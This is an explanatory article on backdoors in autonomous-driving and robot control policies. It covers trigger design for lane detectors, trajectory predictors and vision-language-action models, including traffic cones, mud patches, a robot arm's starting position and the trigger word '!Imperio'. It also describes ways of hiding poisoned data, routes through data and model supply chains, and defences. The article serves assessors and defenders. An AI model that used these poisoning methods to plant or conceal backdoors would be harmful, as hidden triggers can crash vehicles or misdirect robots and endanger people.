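# Backdoors in embodied, robotic and autonomous-driving control policies

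## What a backdoor in a driving or robot controller is

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The model otherwise works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing usually doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors in programs that label images, and have since planted them in models that steer cars, detect obstacles and move robot arms.

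For example, an attacker can put a backdoor in a self-driving car's lane detector, which finds the lane boundaries in the front camera's image so that the car can steer by them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained several lane detectors on data in which they had altered a small number of images. On ordinary roads, these detectors were about as accurate as detectors trained on unaltered data. When two traffic cones stood close together near the boundary of the neighbouring lane, one upright and the other on its side, the detectors reported a lane that bent the wrong way. In a test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into the trees at the roadside. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the usual traffic datasets.

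### The basic terms

A *policy* is a learned function that, at each moment, takes an observation, such as a camera image or the joint angles of a robot arm, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle or a gripper movement. A lane detector is not strictly a policy, because it only outputs the lane's position. A backdoor in it still affects the steering, because the driving software relies on that output.

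Developers mostly train policies by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the model learns to copy recorded demonstrations by a human or another expert. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the demonstrations, the reward or the simulator, which is called *poisoning*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses the term more broadly to cover any interference during training, including direct changes to the model.

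The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data, or of the training steps, that the attacker has altered. In one version of the lane attack, Han and colleagues altered at most 100 of 3,626 training images, or 2.8%. The unit matters because a robot demonstration contains many steps, so altering 1% of the demonstrations can be quite different from altering 1% of the steps.

Nearly every study also reports two other figures. The *clean success rate* is how often the policy completes its task when no trigger is present. The *attack success rate* is how often the trigger produces the attacker's result, and it varies considerably in meaning because papers define that result differently. For an image classifier, it is the share of triggered images that get the wrong label. Han and colleagues argue that this kind of rate suits lane detection badly, since two detectors with the same rate can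 change the car's course by very different amounts. They instead measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one.

### The attacker's two aims as one objective

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, set out what the attacker wants as two conditions. The model must reach the buyer's required accuracy on test data that the attacker has never seen, or the buyer will reject it. And on every input that carries the trigger, it must give a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give. For a policy, the two conditions combine into a single quantity that training tries to make small:

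$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\,\big]\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(T(o)),\,a^{\dagger})\,\big]$$

Here π is the policy and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the set of clean examples, each of which pairs an observation *o* with the right action *a*. The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the desired one, and 𝔼 is the average over the examples. The left-hand term is ordinary training, which teaches the policy to act correctly on clean input. The right-hand term trains it to take the attacker's chosen action *a*† when it receives T(*o*), the same observation with the trigger added. The factor λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Some attackers only want the task to fail, and then any action far from *a* can replace *a*†. In reinforcement learning,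 the attacker's preferred reward replaces the loss, but the two aims stay the same.

An attacker who can only add data to the training set doesn't need to implement this formula, because the victim's own training has the same effect. Training averages the loss over all examples. If a share ρ of them carry the trigger and the attacker's action, the average is (1 − ρ) times the left-hand term plus ρ times the right-hand term, which is equivalent to setting λ to ρ/(1 − ρ). At a poisoning rate of 3%, λ is about 0.03.

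Such a small weight is enough because the two aims hardly compete. The trigger is absent from the clean data, so learning to respond to it does little harm to the model's performance elsewhere. Gu and colleagues picture the result as a second network beside the first that recognises the trigger and overrides the normal answer, although a single network has learned to do both jobs. In their backdoored traffic-sign detector, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

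Their traffic-sign results show how well the first aim can be met, and where it may fall short. One trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign. The backdoored detector read 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained detector, and Gu and colleagues conclude that it would pass a validation test. It probably would, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version with a picture of a bomb as the trigger. Gu and colleagues do not say whether ordinary variation between training runs could account for these drops. Still, comparing accuracy class by class would have given a buyer a reason to question the detector, which the average alone would not.

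Attackers can also make the trigger more exact. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a driving policy whose backdoor is triggered when nearby vehicles move in a particular pattern. The policy's training included a step meant to keep the backdoor inactive unless that exact pattern occurs, so an assessor who tries a trigger that is only roughly right may not detect it.

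### Backdoors, adversarial examples and software flaws

An *adversarial example* is an input altered after training so that a model makes a mistake. Gu and colleagues describe them as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker searches for a weakness that a clean model already has, and the result of that search determines what the altered input looks like. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger freely and makes the model learn it, so the trigger can be as ordinary as a pair of cones. Han and colleagues tried a backdoor because, they argue, physical adversarial examples against lane detectors look strange and often fail when moved to another road.

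The two can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. If a car reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit, either could be the cause. It helps to compare the suspect model with a clean one, which someone trusted has trained on data from another source. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, putting a yellow square on the signs lowered even the clean detector's average accuracy from 90% to 82%, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. The backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%. Without the clean detector's figure, the harm that the square does by itself would be attributed to the backdoor.

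Defending a model against adversarial examples does not necessarily protect it from backdoors. These defences make the model less sensitive to odd changes in its input, whereas a backdoored model responds to a feature it learned from its training data. For this reason, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples.

An ordinary software vulnerability is a flaw in program code, such as one that lets an outsider take over a car's computer. An engineer can find it by reading the code and fix it with a patch. The code that runs a backdoored model may have no flaw, because the unwanted behaviour is in the model's weights. These are often millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them. Ordinary security still matters, since an attacker can reach the training data by breaking into a training server.

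### Modular pipelines and end-to-end policies

Driving and robot controllers have two main designs, and the design determines where a backdoor can be located and what an assessor can inspect.

A *modular pipeline* divides the work among separate modules. Perception turns camera images and LiDAR data (distances measured with laser pulses) into a description of lanes and objects. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can develop each module separately and, as Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, can trace a malfunction to the module that caused it. However, errors pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and then a crash. The effects of a backdoor in perception spread the same way, so the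 car can leave the road even when the planner and controller work correctly. An object detector typically passes on just a box and a label for each object, so a planner that receives a wrong label has little of the original scene to check it against.

An *end-to-end policy* is one learned system that goes from sensor data to a driving action or a planned path. An early example is ALVINN (1989), a small neural network that steered a vehicle using a camera image and a laser range finder. Kapse notes that it is harder to explain why such a model did something, since its behavior can't be traced to separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any system whose learned parts serve one final driving objective. Many of these systems still produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or a map of occupied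 space. Whether a system has them matters when assessing it, because they can be checked for contradictions, such as detecting a pedestrian and planning a path through them. The check is limited, though, because the same poisoned data may have shaped the intermediate outputs too.

Robotics has moved in the same direction. Robots traditionally ran on separate perception, planning and control software. These modular robots can be backdoored too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called TrojanRobot that used a backdoored model as the perception module. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in general-purpose robots towards vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements directly. Developers usually train VLAs to imitate demonstrations from many sources.

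### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* feeds a model recorded data and scores its outputs. If the model outputs "turn left", the recording still continues as the original driver drove it. A *closed-loop test* lets the model act, in a simulator or on real hardware, so that each action changes what the model receives next. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, falls between the two. The tested car's camera views come from a simulator and change as it moves, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to it, so a collision may be one that a real driver in the other vehicle would have avoided by braking.

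Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat. Guan and colleagues warn that the usual open-loop score, the distance between the model's planned path and the human's recorded one, often fails to capture whether a car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. A triggered model that plans a bad path in one frame might correct itself once the trigger has left the picture, or it might never get back on course, and an open-loop test does not show which. The results of *BadDreamer* (2026) have this limitation. Its target is a world model, a network that predicts the coming video frames, and a second model plans the driving from those frames. The backdoor makes a rider vanish from the predicted frames. The study counts a case as unsafe when the planned path continues forward although the car should have given way, and it states that it did not measure collisions in closed loop. Its results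 are evidence of dangerous plans, and measuring a crash rate would need a further experiment.

"Open-loop" has a second, easily confused meaning in robotics. Many VLAs output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it takes in a new image. Li and colleagues call this open-loop execution. It can happen inside a closed-loop test, and the robot cannot correct itself until the chunk ends.

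### From image classifiers to machines that move

Vassilev and colleagues date backdoor poisoning to the work of Gu and colleagues in 2017, and credit Chen and colleagues with a concurrent attack that blended the trigger into the training images. Physical triggers appeared almost from the start. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and in a single photograph their detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Wenger and colleagues later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Han and colleagues describe their attack on lane detection as the first physical backdoor in a model that is not a classifier.

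Published attacks on VLAs date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and some of their triggers no longer resemble stickers. In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the robot arm's starting position. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a backdoor that a particular instruction suppresses even when the physical trigger is present, so a single test with the trigger object on the table could miss it.

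These are researchers' demonstrations. The documented cases of real poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues listed in March 2025 involved a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no vehicle or robot. They also consider such attacks difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

A backdoor affects a controller differently from a classifier, mainly because a controller's actions change what it observes next. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next, but a car that steers wrongly for a second then receives images from a position that its training data may hardly cover. Guan and colleagues describe how errors build up from there until the car leaves its route or collides. The effects of a briefly visible trigger can therefore continue after the trigger is gone.

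Some actions cannot be undone. Li and colleagues give the examples of a misapplied surgical tool and a car that ignores a pedestrian, which no filter can correct afterwards. An attack success rate does not measure whether the harm can be undone, so a backdoor that works one time in ten may be a nuisance in a photo-sorting program but intolerable in a lorry.

The last difference helps the defender somewhat. In a purely digital test, the researcher pastes the trigger into the image file, but on a road or a workbench the trigger has to reach the model through a real sensor, whatever the distance, angle and light. Guo and colleagues say that visible triggers often fail under such conditions, which is partly why they used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. They report attack success above 90% on five VLA models and five real-world tasks, with normal performance unaffected. An assessor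 can conclude little from one trial in which a visible trigger fails, because the same trigger might work in the next trial under better light.

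## Finding out where a trigger could have been planted

An assessor can't try every possible trigger, but can usually narrow the search by finding out who had the chance to plant one. Someone who only uploaded a few demonstrations had far fewer options than someone who trained the model. The assessor therefore starts by listing everything from outside the developer's team that shaped the controller.

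### Listing the outside sources

For each source, the assessor should record the supplier, the version and the date, and then ask what an attacker there could have changed and what they could not. The second answer is just as useful, because it rules some triggers out. Typical answers look like this:

| Outside source | An attacker there could change | Normally out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared demonstration dataset | Images, instructions and movements in the attacker's own uploads | Other people's uploads, the training code |
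| Firm that records demonstrations for sale | Images and movements in everything it delivers | The training run |
| Labelling contractor | Labels or instructions in the batches it handles | The training run, the final weights |
| Pretrained checkpoint (a model someone else has already trained) | All the weights, before release | The developer's own data and later training |
| Fine-tuning service | Training data, training method and final weights | The developer's private tests |
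| Small add-on module | The add-on's weights, which change the base model's output once loaded | The base model's own file |
| Simulator or its 3D objects | How simulated things look and respond | Real recordings and real tests |
| Map supplier | Lane positions, signs and other map entries | Camera images, the weights |
| Fleet data | The scenes cars record, for example by staging them on a road | Which scenes the manufacturer selects, and how it labels them |

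Claims about what a labelling contractor or map supplier could do are inferences from the files they handle. Researchers have examined some of the other routes directly.

A trigger could also have been planted by someone who supplied data to the developer of a pretrained model. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained MolmoAct2, an open VLA, partly on 1,222 public datasets that 377 users had recorded with LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. A company that adapts MolmoAct2 to its own robot, using only its own demonstrations, should still list those 377 users as possible sources of a trigger. It should also list the separate vision-language model that Fang and colleagues used to rewrite the instructions in those datasets, since that model's output became training data.

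Simulators have a similar problem. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that third-party accounts had contributed 2,268 of the 3,358 entries in one simulator's public repository of 3D models. Users had downloaded these third-party models more than 4.29 million times. The paper's attack gives a normal-looking object a false shape in the physics calculation, so a policy learns a grasp that works in simulation and fails on the real object. The attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but a malicious simulator could affect a policy by the same route.

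### How much access an attacker needs

Every paper on backdoors assumes the attacker has a certain level of access, usually described under the heading "threat model". That section is worth reading before the results, because a high attack success rate for an attacker who ran the training is weak evidence of what one who can only upload a file could achieve.

An attacker with the least access adds a few demonstrations to a dataset and never sees the model. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, requires more access. The attacker must be able to alter the data that the victim uses for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and to set the arm's starting position at the time of the attack. They don't know the victim's model and practise on a substitute model.

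Published labels for these levels are not reliable. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots built on large pretrained models, lists the starting-position attack as "white-box", meaning that the attacker can see inside the model, but Guo and colleagues call their own setting black-box. The survey gives the white-box label to seven of the eight attacks it lists under model compromise, and concludes that such attacks typically need control over the training process. That is a fair warning that outsiders can't carry out every attack in the literature, though it probably overstates the access needed for at least the starting-position attack.

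A firm that sells recorded demonstrations could also plant a backdoor through the world model a developer uses to generate more training data from them. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) describe this attack in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. The seller changes only the video frames, by amounts too small to notice. The recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe, but the world model can generate dangerous demonstrations from them. The seller needs the world model's weights. Rathbun and colleagues think this is realistic because world models cost so much to train that most developers will use a public one. They planted a complete backdoor this way in a reinforcement-learning policy, but offer only a proof of concept for VLAs. An assessor whose developer works like this should ask to see the generated data as well as the purchased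 recordings.

At the top level, the attacker controls the training run or publishes the checkpoint. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor, though many developers may assume it does. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who never sees the customer's data can place a backdoor in the parts of a VLA that fine-tuning barely changes. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would, and the attack success rate on a real arm was still 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack. Their rate measures how much of the normal task success the trigger destroys, compared with a clean model.

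An attacker who supplies the simulator is a special case because they can change how the simulated world responds without seeing the rewards the policy collects.

Which levels are realistic depends on the machine. The lowest is realistic for a hobby robot, because anyone can publish a dataset and the owner is likely to use it without asking who made it. A hobbyist who downloads a stranger's finished model is also exposed to the highest level, perhaps without realizing it.

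A factory usually records demonstrations on its own arm, so data uploaded by strangers is less of a concern. The company that installs and trains the system and the publisher of the base model could each plant a trigger in almost any way. The factory can at least question its installer and write the answers into a contract.

A car manufacturer typically trains its own models on data it selects, so outsiders have little chance to plant a trigger. Insiders and contractors are the more likely route, followed by the companies that deliver finished perception modules. The risk from fleet data is harder to judge. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poisoned operational data to plant a weakness in a low-level controller, which a particular driving manoeuvre or patches on the road could then activate. Their attacker alters the data directly, which takes more access than staging an odd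 scene in front of a passing car. But a staged scene would have to get through the manufacturer's selection and labelling.

### The !Imperio study

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested the lowest level of access on a real robot. They used SmolVLA, a small VLA designed to run on affordable hardware. Its developers pretrained it on 481 datasets contributed by the robotics community (*SmolVLA*, 2025).

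The task was to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square, using a low-cost arm called the SO-101. An experienced operator recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera used 320 for training and held back 80. They first trained a shared model on the clean demonstrations, then continued training it in three versions, adding zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations to the 320 clean ones, for poisoning rates of 0%, 0.3% and 0.9%. Each poisoned demonstration had the word "!Imperio" before the instruction and a single fixed arm position in place of all the recorded movements.

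Each version then made 120 attempts on the real arm, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds. With ordinary instructions, all three versions succeeded about half the time. With the trigger word, the version trained on three poisoned demonstrations never succeeded, and the arm locked into the fixed position. The version trained on one succeeded in 6.7% of attempts. The trigger worked anywhere in the instruction, although it came only at the beginning in the poisoned demonstrations, so a tester would not have needed to guess its place.

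The version with no poisoned demonstrations also did worse when "!Imperio" was in the instruction, succeeding in only 27.8% of attempts, apparently because the unfamiliar word confused it. The poisoning therefore explains only the further drop to 6.7% or zero, and the drop from 50% to 27.8% would have happened anyway. The study didn't test other odd words on the poisoned versions, so it doesn't show how specific the trigger was.

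The evidence that normal behaviour was unaffected is also limited. With thirty attempts and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. There was also only one training run for each poisoning rate.

A second measurement shows why an open-loop score can mislead. Bühler and Schutera compared the joint angles that each version predicted with those in the 80 held-back demonstrations, and converted the error to a scale where 1 is best. The version with one poisoned demonstration scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word, although the word had cut its success on the bench to 6.7%. An assessor with only the open-loop score would have passed it. With three poisoned demonstrations the score fell to 0.17, a drop an assessor would easily notice.

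Bühler and Schutera argue, without survey data, that nothing guarantees that contributors to open robot datasets are honest, and that an attacker doesn't need a robot because existing recordings can be reused. Poisoning one percent of the 22,900 demonstrations in SmolVLA's pretraining data would require about 230 poisoned demonstrations. They leave open whether the attack would work at that scale, but cite work on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor across a wide range of model sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, the number of poisoned demonstrations matters more than their share, and a bigger dataset gives little protection.

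### What a 1% poisoning rate means in practice

In a dataset of 500 demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 1% is five demonstrations, which one person could prepare in an afternoon. If every demonstration has 450 time steps, those five contain 2,250 of the dataset's 225,000 steps, again 1%. An attacker who could alter 1% of the steps anywhere in the dataset might instead change four or five steps in every demonstration, leaving none clean.

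Spot checks can easily miss five bad demonstrations in a set of 500. A reviewer who watches 50 at random has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to watch about 225, and would also have to recognise that one as bad. Watching all 500 is simpler and takes about two hours at 15 seconds each.

An average contributor supplies only a small share of a large collection. The LeRobot portion of MolmoAct2's training data has 184 hours and 38,059 demonstrations, about 100 per contributor on average, so an attacker would have to contribute as much as about four average users to poison 1% of it. Fang and colleagues drew only 27% of their pretraining samples from this portion, so that 1% would make up about 0.27% of the samples. The poisoning rate in a paper can differ by a similar factor from the rate in a developer's training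 mix, so an assessor should ask the developer for the mix.

### Controls, and what gets past them

Provenance records list which version of which dataset, from which account, went into which model. They don't show whether a contributor was honest, but if someone later discovers a bad upload, they help identify which models were trained on it. Exact copies or fingerprints of the data matter because, as *LeRobot* (2026) explains, users can stream large datasets without downloading them. A developer who did this may have no copy of the training data, and the hosted version may have changed since.

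A cryptographic signature on the weights shows that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that the platforms hosting models sign them, and that model files follow a common trust standard. Signing would reveal a file swapped on the way to the robot, but it would not stop the attacker Zhou and colleagues describe, who is the publisher and would sign the backdoored file.

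Reviewers check data for different things. SmolVLA's developers chose datasets by robot type, number of demonstrations, general quality and frame coverage. Fang and colleagues checked each dataset's file structure and licence, removed datasets made for evaluation, and applied an automatic quality score, but they describe no search for triggers. Xu and colleagues found that the platforms hosting 3D objects screen for malware, copyright and file format, but none publicly documents a check that an object's physical shape matches its appearance.

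Ordinary data cleaning can still happen to remove a trigger or poisoned demonstrations. The developers of SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 both had a vision-language model rewrite the instructions, because contributors had left placeholders such as "lerobot_test". This might remove a nonsense word like "!Imperio", although the rewriting model also received the original text and could copy it. It would not remove a trigger that is an object on the table. The poisoned demonstrations in the !Imperio study had a frozen image and one unchanging command, so a search for recordings in which nothing moves would probably have found them, but a more careful attacker would use natural-looking movements.

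Reproducible training means that someone else can use the recorded data, code and settings to train the same model, or one that behaves the same. This can expose a fine-tuning service that added something to the run, but if the poison is in the data, repeating the training reproduces the backdoor. It is also expensive. Fang and colleagues released their weights, code and data, but pretraining alone took about 5,760 GPU-hours. For a small model, retraining without the suspect source and comparing the two versions is a better use of the money. Bühler and Schutera could make this kind of comparison because they had an unpoisoned version.

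### Conventional hacking of robots

In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported a flaw that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found in Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots, which use Bluetooth to set up their Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could enter specially written text during setup and then run commands with full administrator rights (NVD, *CVE-2025-35027*, 2025). An infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots nearby.

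Anyone who learns of the flaw can use it, and an owner can look up the affected models in a public database. A patch may be slow to arrive, though. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (August 2026) described two more flaws in one of the humanoids, and no release was confirmed to fix them. A backdoor in a policy, by contrast, is useful only to someone who knows the trigger. No database lists the backdoor, and removing it means retraining or replacing the model.

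In computer security, "backdoor" normally means a hidden way into a machine, so a news report of a robot backdoor is not by itself evidence of a poisoned policy. Red Hot Cyber, for example, mentions that Makris had earlier found a "backdoor" in Unitree's Go1 robot.

An intruder with full control of a robot's computer could replace its model file with a backdoored one. The security company VicOne, in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, considers it plausible that a firmware update could deliver such a model, given weaknesses it has documented in how robots update. Checking the model's signature each time the robot loads it would make this harder, unless the intruder can also switch off the check.

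### Whether it has happened

As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a backdoor in the policy of a deployed vehicle or robot. The best-known attacks on production cars were demonstrations that used adversarial examples rather than backdoors. An article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Tencent researchers used stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes into oncoming traffic, and how McAfee researchers used stickers on a speed-limit sign to make a car accelerate to 85 miles per hour in a 35 zone. The article also quotes an expert, Lohn, who believes that criminals or other hostile groups have carried out attacks like these, but it gives no case.

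The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because a backdoored system's failures can look like ordinary malfunctions. If a car brakes for no apparent reason or a robotic arm drops a part, few investigators would think to test the model for a trigger. The cause would be hard to establish without the sensor recording and the exact model file that was running, so an operator should keep both after any unexplained incident.

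## Checking lane detection, trajectory prediction and driving planners

Researchers have planted backdoors at several points between a car's camera and its steering. An object beside the road can trigger a backdoor in a lane detector, and the way another car brakes can trigger one in a model that predicts traffic. A planner can also go wrong because the model that feeds it omits a cyclist. Each case needs its own test. The assessor also has to trace any error through to the planned path, since a detector's mistake matters only if the car acts on it.

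### Traffic cones and lane detectors

Han and colleagues needed a trigger that wouldn't look odd to a developer checking the training images and wouldn't appear by chance on a normal drive, so they chose traffic cones. Cones are common, but a fallen one beside an upright one in the right position is rare, so a test drive past ordinary roadworks is unlikely to activate the backdoor.

Han and colleagues assume an attacker who works for a company that labels images for a car manufacturer and doesn't know which detector the manufacturer will train. They altered the data in two ways. The simpler was to add the cones to an image and redraw a lane boundary so that it crossed into the lane on the left. Anyone who looks closely at such an image can see that the label is wrong.

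The other way works because training software shrinks images before the model receives them. At full size, the altered image shows a right-hand bend with a correct label and no cones. After shrinking, it shows a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. A reviewer would notice this only by looking at the shrunken images, and Han and colleagues think few would, because shrinking is normally built into the training program. An assessor can ask to see the images as the model received them.

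Han and colleagues tested four lane detectors that use different methods. SCNN classifies each pixel, LaneATT adjusts a set of template lines, UltraFast picks the lane's position in each row of the image, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve. The table gives the average angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel for the version of the attack that uses wrong labels. Each test used 50 images with the cones and the same 50 without them.

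| Detector | Clean detector, cones present | Backdoored detector, no cones | Backdoored detector, cones present |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

The cones barely affected a clean detector, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the error. A car heading 23° off course would cross a 3.7-metre-wide lane in less than 10 metres. The number of altered images had little effect, and only 20 of them, about 0.6% of the training set, were enough to produce errors of 15.8° to 24.6°. The version of the attack with correct labels produced errors of 21° to 35°.

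Han and colleagues also tried the attack outdoors, in a car park and on an ordinary road, with a small unmanned vehicle and a development car that runs Baidu's Apollo driving software. They provide pictures and videos of these tests but do not report how many attempts they made, so the tests show that the attack can work on a road but not how often it does.

### Triggers that survive changes of view, light and weather

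On a real road, the viewing angle changes as the car approaches the trigger, and the light varies. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such changes affect the cone attack. They varied the trigger's position, shape, size and viewing angle in the test images, then added sunlight, shadow, rain or snow. They also built an attack whose trigger is a patch of brown specks with no fixed shape, which looks like mud on the road or dirt on the lens.

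In the main experiment, the attacker wants the detector to report every lane shifted to one side. The attack success rate is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. With LaneATT and unchanged images, the rate was 94.2% for the cones and 94.4% for the mud. Moving the cones lowered their rate to 55.3%, and sunlight lowered it to 51.4%. The mud's rates under the same changes were 86.5% and 92.0%. Averaged over all conditions, the rates for the four detectors tested ranged from 67% to 72% with the cones and from 83% to 95% with the mud.

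Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain white square as a trigger, and it scored about 53% on PolyLaneNet in every condition, including the unchanged one. A score of about 50% therefore seems to be roughly what a detector gets when it ignores the trigger, not a sign that the attack works half the time. If that is right, the cones did nothing in sunlight, and a tester who had put exactly the right cones on the road on a bright day would have seen normal driving and cleared a backdoored detector.

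A trigger that works in more conditions is generally easier to find by accident. Ten photographs of mud that Zhang and colleagues had not used in training also activated their backdoor, so ordinary driving on dirty roads might well expose it.

The rate can also be uninformative for some attacks. When attackers tried to make the detector report bends as straight, even the simplest triggers scored above 86%, and the mud trigger scored only 0.45 points higher on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector's normal predictions may already overlap heavily with the attacker's target in this case.

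Most of these experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, far more than the cone attack needed on unchanged images. At 1%, the mud trigger's average score was between 67% and 88%, depending on the detector.

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues ran a small Jetbot robot at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track, 20 times in each of nine settings, and counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane. On a clean track it left its lane once or twice in 20 runs. With stickers of mud on the track it left 18 or 19 times, and with a slightly dirty lens 15 to 17 times. All 180 runs used the backdoored detector, so there is no figure for how often the robot would leave its lane with a clean detector and the same mud. Han and colleagues did make that comparison for the cones, and an assessor should insist on it.

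Newer attacks are designed more carefully to get past people who review the data. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to paint a trigger that matches its surroundings into the part of each scene where the detector is most sensitive. They report an average attack success rate 10.87% higher than earlier methods on four detectors. Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, theirs has to know which detector the manufacturer will use. A reviewer who looks for the same odd object in the same corner of many images would probably miss these triggers.

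### A nearby car's past movement as the trigger

A trajectory predictor receives the positions of the surrounding vehicles over about the last two seconds, usually with a map of the lanes, and predicts where one of them will go over the next few seconds. The planner uses the prediction to decide whether to brake or pull out. A movement can trigger a backdoor in the predictor. When the attacker drives near the victim in a particular way, the predictor outputs a false path, possibly for a third vehicle. If that path cuts across the victim's lane, the victim may brake hard for a car that is going straight on.

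Researchers usually score trajectory predictors by *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the predicted and true positions along the whole path, and *final displacement error*, the distance between them at the end of the path.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) sorted possible triggers into four types and tested them on Autobot, a 2021 predictor, using nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When limited to one prediction, Autobot without poisoning had an average error of 3.5 metres and a final error of about 8 metres.

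- A *spatial* trigger is a car in a certain place, such as 25 metres behind the vehicle whose path the model predicts. Autobot learned it well only at a poisoning rate of 30%, and its average error on clean data rose to 3.9 metres. Other cars are often in that place innocently, which probably confused the model.
- A *temporal* trigger is a manoeuvre, such as braking, from any position. At 30%, Autobot's clean error with the braking trigger was above 5 metres, which a developer would notice. A rarer sequence of slowing, speeding up and slowing again did less damage, with a clean error of 3.8 metres.
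- A *behavioural* trigger is a car that copies another vehicle's movements. At 10%, Autobot learned it while its average clean error changed by no more than 5 centimetres. The attacker would have to drive two cars in step, though.
- A *composite* trigger combines types, for example a car that brakes in a particular place, and needs only one attacking car.

The composite trigger is the most practical of these, and it worked at a poisoning rate of 5%. It raised the average distance between the predicted and true paths from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the attacker wanted the model to predict braking, and to 4.6 metres for a right turn. On clean data the error rose by less than a metre. The trigger worked even when the attacking car was behind the vehicle whose path the model predicted, where it should have little influence. An assessor can therefore treat a prediction that changes sharply because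 of a car behind as suspicious.

Many trajectory predictors output several possible paths, and the usual score counts only the one closest to the true path. Messaoud and colleagues warn that this score may hide a backdoor that affects only the other paths. The planner may still react to those, so an assessor should compare all the predicted paths.

Messaoud and colleagues tried three defences. One was checking whether predicted paths leave the road, which worked for the false right turn but not for false braking. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the share of such paths rose from 5% to 9% for the false right turn but did not rise for false braking, because a car that brakes stays on the road. Another defence, hiding parts of the traffic data during training, weakened the backdoor at low poisoning rates but did not prevent it.

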